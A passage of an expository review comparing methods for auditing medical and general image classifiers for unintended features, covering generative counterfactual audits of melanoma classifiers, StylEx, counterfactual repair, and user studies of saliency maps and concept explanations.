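In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used explanations annotated by dermatologists to look for unintended features in five classifiers for melanoma, a form of skin cancer. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), contains another account, more cautious in places.

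| Classifier | Origin | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic | A reproduction of a well-known classifier, trained on the same images |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic | The original network, an earlier version of one approved for use in Europe |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | The app's own network |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | The app's own network, with different cropping |
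| SIIM-ISIC | Competition | A smaller imitation of the winning entry, with 3 networks instead of 90 |

The task was to tell melanomas from harmless look-alikes such as moles. DeGrave and colleagues used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They also measured accuracy on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only collection certain not to overlap with any classifier's training data, and found that none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it.

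### Training a generator against a classifier

The researchers trained a separate image generator for each classifier and each of the two larger collections, ten in all. A generator $G$ takes a photograph $x$ and a target level $c$ from 0 to 9, and produces an altered photograph. If $f$ is the classifier's score for melanoma and $c_0$ is the level that matches its score for the original photograph, training pushes the generator towards

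$$f(G(x,c)) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05, \qquad G(G(x,c),\,c_0) \approx x$$

The first condition requires the classifier to give the new image the desired score, which is about 0.95 for $c = 9$. The second requires the generator to be able to undo its alteration, which keeps the new image close to the old one. The third makes the images realistic. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish altered images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

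DeGrave and colleagues started from a method in which the discriminator compared each altered image only with real images that had received a similar score. Suppose ruler markings are common in high-scoring images, but the classifier ignores them. Adding a ruler would make an altered image look more like the real high-scoring ones, so the generator might add it, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier used rulers. The coats in SECA's table pose the same problem, since they accompanied the prediction without necessarily affecting it. DeGrave and colleagues had the discriminator compare altered images with all real images instead, so that adding a ruler would no longer help the generator.

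They also relaxed the second condition, judging by eye when the changes were large enough to see. When they retrained a generator from scratch, the same attributes differed between the altered images, so the findings don't depend on a single training run. But every run used the same design, so any bias in that design would appear each time.

### Two readers and 960 pairs

The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against changes that the generator makes to every image, such as a slight blur.

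DeGrave and colleagues kept an image only if, for all five classifiers, its altered versions received the intended predictions and two dermatologists saw no visual faults in them. They used 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images that passed, giving 192 pairs per classifier and 960 in total. Using the same images throughout makes the classifiers easier to compare, but it excludes any image that even one of the five generators handled badly, and those images may differ from the rest.

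Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, judged the pairs independently. Software shuffled the pairs from different classifiers and hid which version the classifier had called malignant. The dermatologists said which version looked more like a melanoma, then described each difference in their own words and noted its direction. After each dermatologist had judged 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list of preset terms, to which the dermatologists could still add. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so one classifier's 192 pairs would take each dermatologist about five hours, not counting the screening.

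For each classifier, attribute and direction, the final score is the average over the images $I$ and the readers $E$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{|I|\,|E|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{e \in E} s_{e,i}$$

Here $s_{e,i}$ is 1 if reader $e$ recorded the difference in image $i$ and 0 otherwise. If one dermatologist recorded a darker lesion in the malignant version of 70 of 100 pairs and the other in 50, the score would be 0.60. DeGrave and colleagues assigned an attribute to one direction only if its score in that direction was more than twice its score in the other.

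Because the score is an average, 0.30 could mean that both dermatologists noticed an attribute in 30% of the pairs, or that one noticed it in 60% and the other never did. DeGrave reports that the two usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared, and advises against giving much weight to small differences in frequency.

### Dark lesions, hair and pink skin

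These are some of the main findings:

| Attribute | Effect on the prediction | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant, for all five | Yes |
| Atypical network of pigment | More malignant on dermoscopic images for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
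| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Not in established guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on clinical ones | Not an established sign |
| Texture of the surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |
| Pinker skin | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No, probably lighting or colour balance |
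| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant on clinical images | No |

Lesion darkness was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists recorded it in most pairs. This is reassuring because darkness is a medically sensible feature, but such features can still cause mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the research team would have biopsied it for the same reasons. ModelDerm's error on one melanoma is harder to justify. The version it classified as malignant had a lighter lesion, redder skin and less hair.

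The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which version looked more like a melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm, whose predictions matched theirs less often than chance on dermoscopic images, which it was not trained on. Scanoma's predictions matched theirs best, but other classifiers were more accurate, so checking agreement with experts cannot replace measuring accuracy.

Even with expert review, it was sometimes unclear whether a feature was unintended. Hair can be a clue to a lesion's location on the body, and brown spots can indicate sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage around melanomas more often than around harmless moles, so a classifier that uses the spots may be using real medical information. The names of features also differed between accounts. For Scanoma and ModelDerm, the 2023 account reports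 an effect of textured skin, such as skin grooves, while the thesis reports the same finding as reticulation (a net-like pattern).

In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier's training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes raised the melanoma score on clinical photographs, but on dermoscopic images hair usually lowered it. Checking an explanation for either effect would require access to the training images.

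DeGrave and colleagues expect that saliency maps would have missed most of these attributes. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because a map that marks the whole lesion looks the same whether the classifier uses its darkness, its number of colours or its pigment network. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep*, co-author Su-In Lee similarly notes that attributes of skin overlap and appear as textures and tones. A pair of altered images can also show that something is missing. Scanoma misclassified one harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like pattern. The pattern was visible in the altered version that Scanoma called benign, whereas SECA's annotators would have had nothing to name in the original.

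### Checking the colour directly

An altered pair usually differs in several ways at once. If the malignant version has a darker lesion, pinker skin and less hair, any of the three could account for most of the change in the score. DeGrave and colleagues argue that every difference affects the score, because a change that didn't would not help their generator meet its training objective. Their training procedure makes such changes less likely but can't rule them out.

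They therefore tested one attribute, colour, without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, using a standard formula that separates colour from brightness, and recorded each classifier's new scores. Consistent with the dermatologists' findings, a pink tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different camera or lamp could produce a similar tint and so could change a patient's result.

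The shift changed the lesion's colour as well as the skin's, so the test shows that overall colour balance matters but doesn't establish that the classifiers use the surrounding skin. A similar test of brightness was inconclusive. The dermatologists had often recorded darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, which could reflect either dimmer lighting or a darker skin tone. The 2023 account says this observation helps explain why such classifiers do worse on dark skin. DeGrave adds that the brightness results varied considerably with the method used to change brightness, and leaves the question open.

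DeGrave and colleagues did not test the other attributes this way because no available tool could reliably add or remove an attribute such as an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. Auditors can sometimes change the skin itself. DeGrave and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers compared a classifier's outputs before and after marking patients' skin with surgical ink, and found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. Photographing a mole before and after shaving the skin around it would test the effect of hair.

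### Eyeliner and blood tests

A workflow from Google changes one attribute at a time. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to eight tasks with photographs of the outer eye and retina and chest X-rays. Their generator, StylEx, learns to reproduce each image while preserving the classifier's output. It represents an image as many numbers, called coordinates. Software raises and lowers each coordinate by a fixed amount, measures the effect on the prediction, and ranks the coordinates by the share of images in which the predicted probability changes by more than 0.15. It discards coordinates that push the prediction in inconsistent directions.

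For each of the top coordinates, a panel then looks at images in which that coordinate has been increased or decreased. The panel includes a medical specialist, machine-learning engineers and social scientists. The specialist says what seems to have changed, and the whole panel discusses why that might help the classifier.

A cataract classifier responded to the spoke-shaped cloudiness that doctors look for, which suggests that the workflow can find real signs. But it also found that thicker eyeliner raised another classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin, which doctors use to diagnose anaemia. Thicker eyeliner also raised the prediction that the patient was female. Because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex.

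The eyeliner example also shows why Lang and colleagues warn that their method does not establish causes. The altered images are good evidence that something about the eyeliner affects the classifier, but they provide no evidence about what affects haemoglobin. The panel's explanations of how the link arose in the data are hypotheses that need separate testing.

One such hypothesis concerned a classifier that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays. It was less likely to predict that a patient was Black when the collarbones sat higher relative to the lungs. Collarbones tend to look higher in X-rays taken at the bedside. The panel expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, because they have higher hospitalisation rates, but this would have produced the opposite effect. In this collection, however, White patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays than of the standard ones.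 In a 2024 summary of the work, Lang and Cole-Lewis report that they checked the proportions and that the direction matched the classifier's behaviour.

Darker images raised the score of a classifier that detected abnormal chest X-rays. The panel again suspected that bedside X-rays were the reason, since they vary more in exposure and often show sicker patients. Lang and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the images were over- or underexposed, so a developer should darken and brighten some X-rays to check which change raises the score before acting on this finding.

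Separate coordinates are easier to interpret than a pair of images with many differences, but a coordinate may not correspond to anything people can name. Lang and colleagues found some clearly visible changes that the experts could not describe or explain. They also expect StylEx to struggle with clinical photographs of skin, where backgrounds, angles and lighting vary. DeGrave and colleagues were able to work with 889 such photographs, using a different kind of generator and discarding images with visible faults.

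### Make-up in a smile classifier

The two medical studies were exploratory and used software to search for attributes. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, instead used altered images for validation. They chose attributes that should be irrelevant to whether a person is smiling, such as make-up or a beard, and tested whether changing them affected a smile classifier.

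Their generator turns a list of 128 numbers, $z$, into a picture of a face. To find the direction that adds an attribute $a$, they took the lists for 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without, and fitted a boundary between the two groups. The direction $d_a$ points straight across that boundary. The classifier's sensitivity is the average change in its score $f$ after a step in that direction:

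$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(G(z + d_a)) - f(G(z))\right]$$

If make-up raised the score by 0.2 for half of the faces and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half, $S$ would be 0. Denton and colleagues therefore also counted how often the answer changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" and how often it changed from "smiling" to "not smiling".

Altering make-up, apparent age or hair colour changed the classifier's answer for some faces, although the mouth looked nearly the same. But the direction for heavy make-up sometimes also changed hair length or removed a beard. These attributes are correlated in the celebrity photographs that Denton and colleagues used to train the generator, and it had not fully separated them. The classifier's apparent sensitivity to make-up could therefore partly be sensitivity to beards.

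Unaltered photographs don't resolve this either. The classifier wrongly detected a smile in 19.0% of unsmiling people with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without, but also in 16.5% of unsmiling people labelled as women and 11.9% of those labelled as men. The make-up gap may therefore reflect other differences between the groups. Denton and colleagues propose asking people which attributes they see change in each pair of images. They themselves judged the mouths, and left a larger study with human raters to future work.

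A generator can also leave out changes that matter. DeGrave warns that networks like the one in the melanoma audit are poor at large changes of shape, so they might never make a lesion bigger, even if the classifier relies on size. The dermatologists would then be unable to notice that reliance. The generator is also likely to omit features that are rare in the photographs, such as stitches. A feature's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores it.

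### What access an outside auditor needs

The workflows differ in how much of the classifier they require:

| Workflow | Access to the classifier | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SECA with LIME | Outputs | Photographs to explain |
| SECA with SmoothGrad | Gradients | Photographs to explain |
| Shifting the colour of every image | Outputs | Photographs to alter |
| Changing chosen attributes, as Denton and colleagues did | Outputs | Labelled images to train a generator |
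| Training a generator against the classifier, as in the melanoma audit | Gradients | Hundreds of similar images, not necessarily its training set |
| StylEx | Gradients and internal activity | Similar images, usually the training set |
| Tracing a feature to its origin in the data | None | The training set and its records |

An auditor who can see only a classifier's outputs can therefore test for a suspected feature quite rigorously. Searching for unknown features is harder with outputs alone, because the usual methods for training a generator require calculating how each small change in the picture would affect the score.

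DeGrave and colleagues could get this information from the two apps because the apps run their networks on the phone rather than on a company's server. They unpacked the installation files, extracted the networks and rebuilt them in software that computes gradients. The rebuilt Scanoma network's outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original's on 1,000 test images.

The developers of several other prominent systems declined to share their networks. ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because of commercial plans, so the audit covers a version from 2018 rather than the one approved in Europe. An audit that relies on developers' goodwill will tend to cover old or academic systems and may miss the ones that patients use.

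*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at minimum be able to query the trained system and see its outputs. This level of access provides evidence about the actual product, works for any design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than outputs. The two positions are compatible, and the melanoma audit supports both. The colour test needed only outputs and gave the clearest single result, but the researchers knew to try pink because of generators they had trained using gradients, which outputs alone don't provide.

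Training time is another barrier. Each of the ten generators took between one week and one month to train on a single graphics card. If a developer updated the classifier, the auditor would have to train a new generator and consult the dermatologists again.

### Using the judgements to repair a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues did not try to repair the classifiers. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a way for a developer to make such repairs using similar judgements.

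A classifier for blond hair might learn to associate blondness with women. Software alters a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier no longer labels the hair blond, and the result is a blond man. A *teacher*, who can be a person, compares the two pictures and says whether the hair colour has changed. It hasn't, so the software adds the new picture to the training set with the label "blond". After many such corrections, the developer retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The teacher needs to recognise blond hair but doesn't have to guess in advance that gender is the problem.

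Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five tasks. They measured accuracy separately for each of the two classes with and without the unintended feature, then averaged the four results so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. Random guessing would give an average of 50%.

| Task | Unintended feature | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
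| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle in rats | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Bender and colleagues write that CFKD won by a wide margin on every task except the tissue samples. This overstates the result for blond hair, where the margin was 1.6 points. However, the competing methods had an advantage, because the researchers supplied them with information about which images contained the unintended feature.

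The results provide little evidence of how well human experts would do as teachers, because the teacher in most of the experiments was another neural network, trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, for one round and with a weaker correlation. The human improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its performance to chance. But anyone can see whether a square has become brighter. For the follicles, a teacher has to judge the layers of cells around an egg, and an expert could make mistakes or disagree with colleagues, as the two dermatologists sometimes did.

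The repair also depends heavily on the software that alters the images. When Bender and colleagues replaced theirs with an older method, ACE, accuracy rose to 79.4% for smiling but stayed at 51.1% for the squares and 55.3% for the tissue samples. They attribute such failures partly to a bias towards changing few pixels. A copyright tag is small, but the background of the squares fills most of the picture. This is direct evidence that a generator's bias can hide an unintended feature. An auditor who had used only ACE might have concluded that the background didn't matter.

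In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods in a deliberately difficult test that used few images, very few of which broke the correlation. CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently, and methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so no independent group has yet confirmed CFKD's advantage. The four competing methods require labels showing which images contain the unintended feature, and Delzer and Bender tested them with both the true labels and labels obtained by grouping similar saliency maps. They studied one unintended feature at a time, whereas the dermatologists found several in each melanoma classifier.

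Choosing between repaired versions of the classifier was also difficult. If only a handful of validation images show, for example, a melanoma without the usual hair or lighting, one or two lucky predictions can decide which version looks best. Bender and colleagues suggest instead measuring the share of altered validation images in which the expert acting as teacher agrees that the right feature has changed. This doesn't require many rare photographs, but the expert must judge a new set of images after every round of retraining.

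## A blinded trial of explanations for finding unknown faults

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments for this situation. They trained faulty classifiers and measured how far the explanations for these classifiers differed from those for sound ones. They then asked 200 people to judge a classifier, warning only some of them that it might use an unintended feature. One of the researchers, Been Kim, had helped develop two of the methods they tested, SmoothGrad and TCAV.

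### Classifiers with a confirmed fault

The experiments covered three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The researchers planted one of three features in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty". They call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible, because people can easily overlook it.

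To confirm that a classifier $f$ used the planted feature $c$ to recognise class $j$, they calculated a *spurious score*:

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the feature and $x \oplus c$ is the same image with the feature added. Suppose a classifier assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a classifier as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. A classifier counted as normal could still have used another unintended feature.

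### What the saliency maps revealed

The researchers made saliency maps in four ways: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look. As a rule of thumb, they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural images score below 0.005.

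They used the index for three measures:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty classifier's map for an image with the feature, and an ideal map that marks only the feature | The map reveals the feature |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal classifiers' maps for an image without the feature | Nothing in the map would alert an auditor |
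| False alarm | The faulty and normal classifiers' maps for an image with the feature | A normal classifier can look faulty |

These are the scores for SmoothGrad:

| Measure | Hands, tag | Knees, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur | Knees, blur | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
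| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

When the tag was in the picture, the faulty classifier's map usually marked it. The maps were much worse at marking the blur.

The false alarms are more worrying, because a map can mark a tag that the classifier ignores. In a second version of that measure, Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal classifier's map for a tagged image with the ideal map that marks only the tag. SmoothGrad scored 0.53 for hands, 0.48 for knees and 0.73 for dogs, not far below the faulty classifier's 0.66, 0.49 and 0.76. Guided Backprop was the best at marking a tag the classifier did use, but it also had the most false alarms.

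The cause-for-concern measure is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest for their conclusion that the maps don't reveal a visible feature the auditor doesn't know about. For three of the four methods, the scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule, or barely above it. The faulty classifier's maps therefore looked quite different from the normal one's, even without a tag in the picture. Only Guided Backprop, at 0.64 to 0.75, clearly supports their conclusion. The other three methods scored even lower for the blur, which would mean that an unknown blur is easier to notice than an unknown tag, and that is implausible given how poorly the maps mark the blur.

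These low scores don't show that the maps would alert an auditor either. Two normal networks trained from different random starting points may also produce different maps, so a score of 0.39 is hard to interpret without knowing how much those maps differ. An auditor also has only one classifier, with no normal version to compare it with.

The measure also defines an unknown feature narrowly, as one that appears in none of the auditor's images. This fits an outside auditor who uses X-rays from another hospital. But a developer with the training images would find the tag on every pre-puberty X-ray, whether or not anyone suspected it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tags on the horse photographs this way.

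### Testing concepts and ranking training images

TCAV tests whether a class score rises when the network's internal activity moves towards a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method, which lets users define concepts after training by supplying example images. An auditor can therefore test whether the wrist matters for a trained classifier's "pre-puberty" class.

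For the hands, Adebayo and colleagues' concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions. For the dogs, the concepts included floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. Crowd workers looked at one picture of each breed, and the researchers applied the workers' answers to the whole breed.

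When the researchers supplied the planted feature as a concept, TCAV detected the classifier's reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they used only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of the faulty and normal classifiers. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it suggests that an auditor looking at a chart of scores for finger joints and wrists would have no reason to suspect a tag. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps.

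ACE finds its own concepts, but it may not solve this problem because its first step, cutting images into segments, often failed to isolate the planted features. When Adebayo and colleagues tried that step on pictures with these features, it separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The third kind of explanation, *training-point ranking*, lists the training images that most affected a prediction. It estimates how the error on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ had slightly more weight:

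$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error, $\hat\theta$ is the network's learned parameters, and $H$ describes how the average error curves around them. The two gradients show how each image would push those parameters, so a training image is influential if its push strongly affects the error on the test image. Because influence is hard to calculate for a large network, the researchers used a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

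One way to judge such a ranking is by the share of top training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose when the classifier was faulty, so the fault made the ranking look better. To find the fault, an auditor would have to start with a tagged X-ray and notice that the top training images had tags too.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

In the trial, people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided them into an informed group, which they told about possible spurious signals, and an uninformed group, which they did not. The explanations came from SmoothGrad, TCAV or training-point ranking, and a control condition showed only the classifier's predictions. These are the median ratings:

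| Explanation | Normal classifier, uninformed | Faulty classifier, uninformed | Normal classifier, informed | Faulty classifier, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the informed TCAV users rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2. In every uninformed group, at least half of the ratings for the faulty classifier were 3 or higher. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know what to look for.

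The explanations did not get people to reject the faulty classifier, but they did make some difference. Without explanations, uninformed people rated the faulty classifier 4, the same as the normal one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated it one point lower than the normal one. In the reported results, uninformed people's ratings of the faulty classifier differed significantly from the ratings without explanations for all three kinds of explanation. This would be useful in a company where a rating of 3 led to further tests.

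The table also has little evidence that the warning made TCAV more effective. Informed TCAV users rated both classifiers one point lower than uninformed users, so the gap between the ratings of the normal and faulty classifiers stayed at one point. The warning may have made these users more sceptical of any classifier.

However, one-point differences between medians are not very reliable. Informed people without explanations rated the faulty classifier higher than the normal one, though there is no obvious reason why they should.

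*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, summarises the trial more favourably, reporting that saliency maps help people detect spurious correlations under some conditions and that concept-based explanations help more. But concept-based explanations helped more only in the informed group. In the uninformed group, TCAV and SmoothGrad had the same medians.

The trial can't show whether the content of the explanations caused the lower ratings. An unfamiliar heatmap or chart may make people cautious whatever it contains, and users of training-point rankings rated both classifiers 3. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes studies with a control group that received uninformative explanations. That group became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, which suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none. A similar group in the 2022 trial would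 have shown how much of the drop from 4 to 3 came from the content of the explanations.

Ratings also don't show who found the fault, because a person can give a low rating for the wrong reason. In the husky study, three readers checked whether each student had mentioned the snow. Adebayo and colleagues also asked people for their reasons, but their published results are ratings.

Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 97 had some familiarity with the field, and 52 had none. Specialists might have done better, although most of the practitioners in the bird study also overlooked faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them.

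### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the three measures are hard to interpret. They made one set of ideal heatmaps, in which the faulty classifier's maps marked only the planted stripe wherever it was present, and another set of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 0.991 for cause for concern and the noise scored 0.996, so this measure could not distinguish between them.

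This criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean that a score of 0.39 in the original experiments was just noise. Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images score close to 0 on the same index, so the two groups probably calculated it with different settings. This is another reason not to rely on fixed cut-offs for weak and high similarity.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal model. For each planted feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The *explainer divergence score* is the second classifier's accuracy on this test, and guessing would score about 0.5.

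The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average error $\ell$, measured in bits, is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

$P_{\text{faulty}}$ and $P_{\text{normal}}$ are the distributions of explanations from faulty and normal models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. Unlike the earlier measures, accuracy means the same thing for maps, concepts and training images.

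They tested it on two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or faint noise as the planted feature:

| Explanation | First collection: square, stripe, noise | Second collection: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
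| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

In the second collection, the maps revealed which models were faulty almost every time, even for images that did not contain the planted feature and did not belong to the class it marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person to a fault. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about a model's faults that people often can't perceive.

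This is compatible with the trial, in which people were the ones who struggled. But the second classifier had learned from 70 faulty models, all with the same planted feature, so it was not looking for an unknown fault either. An auditor who could train such models would already know what to test for, and could add the feature to some images and see whether the predictions changed. The near-perfect scores could also come from a general difference between models trained on altered and unaltered images, such as the overall strength of their gradients. It would be more useful to know whether a second classifier trained on models that used stripes could recognise a model that used a square.

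### When wrong labels reveal the fault

In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and a saliency map, rated the classifier on the same kind of five-point scale, and gave a reason. All of them had maps. These are some of the median ratings:

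| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to use the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |

People firmly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on wrong predictions to reject a classifier whose last layer the researchers had reset to random numbers, and one tested on breeds it had never learned.

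Saliency maps made people suspicious of the classifier that used the background. The researchers' conclusion that people fail to identify defective models with these maps is therefore too pessimistic about this classifier. For each kind of map, most people said the reason for their rating was that the map had not marked the part of the picture they expected. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the normal classifier. Ratings varied more than for the other faults, though, and some people still recommended the classifier.

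The background may have been easier to recognise as a fault than a small tag, because a map that marks everything except the dog looks wrong to anyone. In the 2022 trial, SmoothGrad users gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3. The studies differed in too many ways to tell whether the planted feature explains this result.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the task may have encouraged people to rely on the labels, since many people can recognise a wrongly labelled dog. It is unclear what people would do with images whose labels most of them couldn't judge, such as X-rays.

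### Accepting a single prediction

Two larger studies tested whether explanations help people decide if a single prediction is right, which is a different task from auditing a classifier. If a classifier correctly labels a duck because of the water, someone judging the prediction should accept it, but an auditor should still record the water as a possible fault.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), analysed the answers of 320 lay people. Everyone saw a picture, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. A third of the pictures contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier. The figures show how often people correctly accepted or rejected the label:

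| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images from the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was no better than a map unrelated to the classifier. Similar training images helped most on ImageNet, but on the dog breeds both these images and the Extremal Perturbation maps significantly reduced accuracy. Maps did help on unaltered ImageNet photographs. After weighting the photographs by how often easy and hard cases occur, accuracy was 84.8% with confidence scores alone and as high as 88.8% with a map.

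Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that overlapped more with the object led to better decisions. The correlation between overlap, measured as intersection over union, and people's accuracy was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases. So auditors who rank maps by overlap, as *Shared Interest* proposes, can't assume that the highest-scoring maps are the most useful to people.

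In December 2025, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reported a similar test with skin images. They asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanomas from moles, and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or with a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. This is how the AI's advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points:

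| Explanation | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
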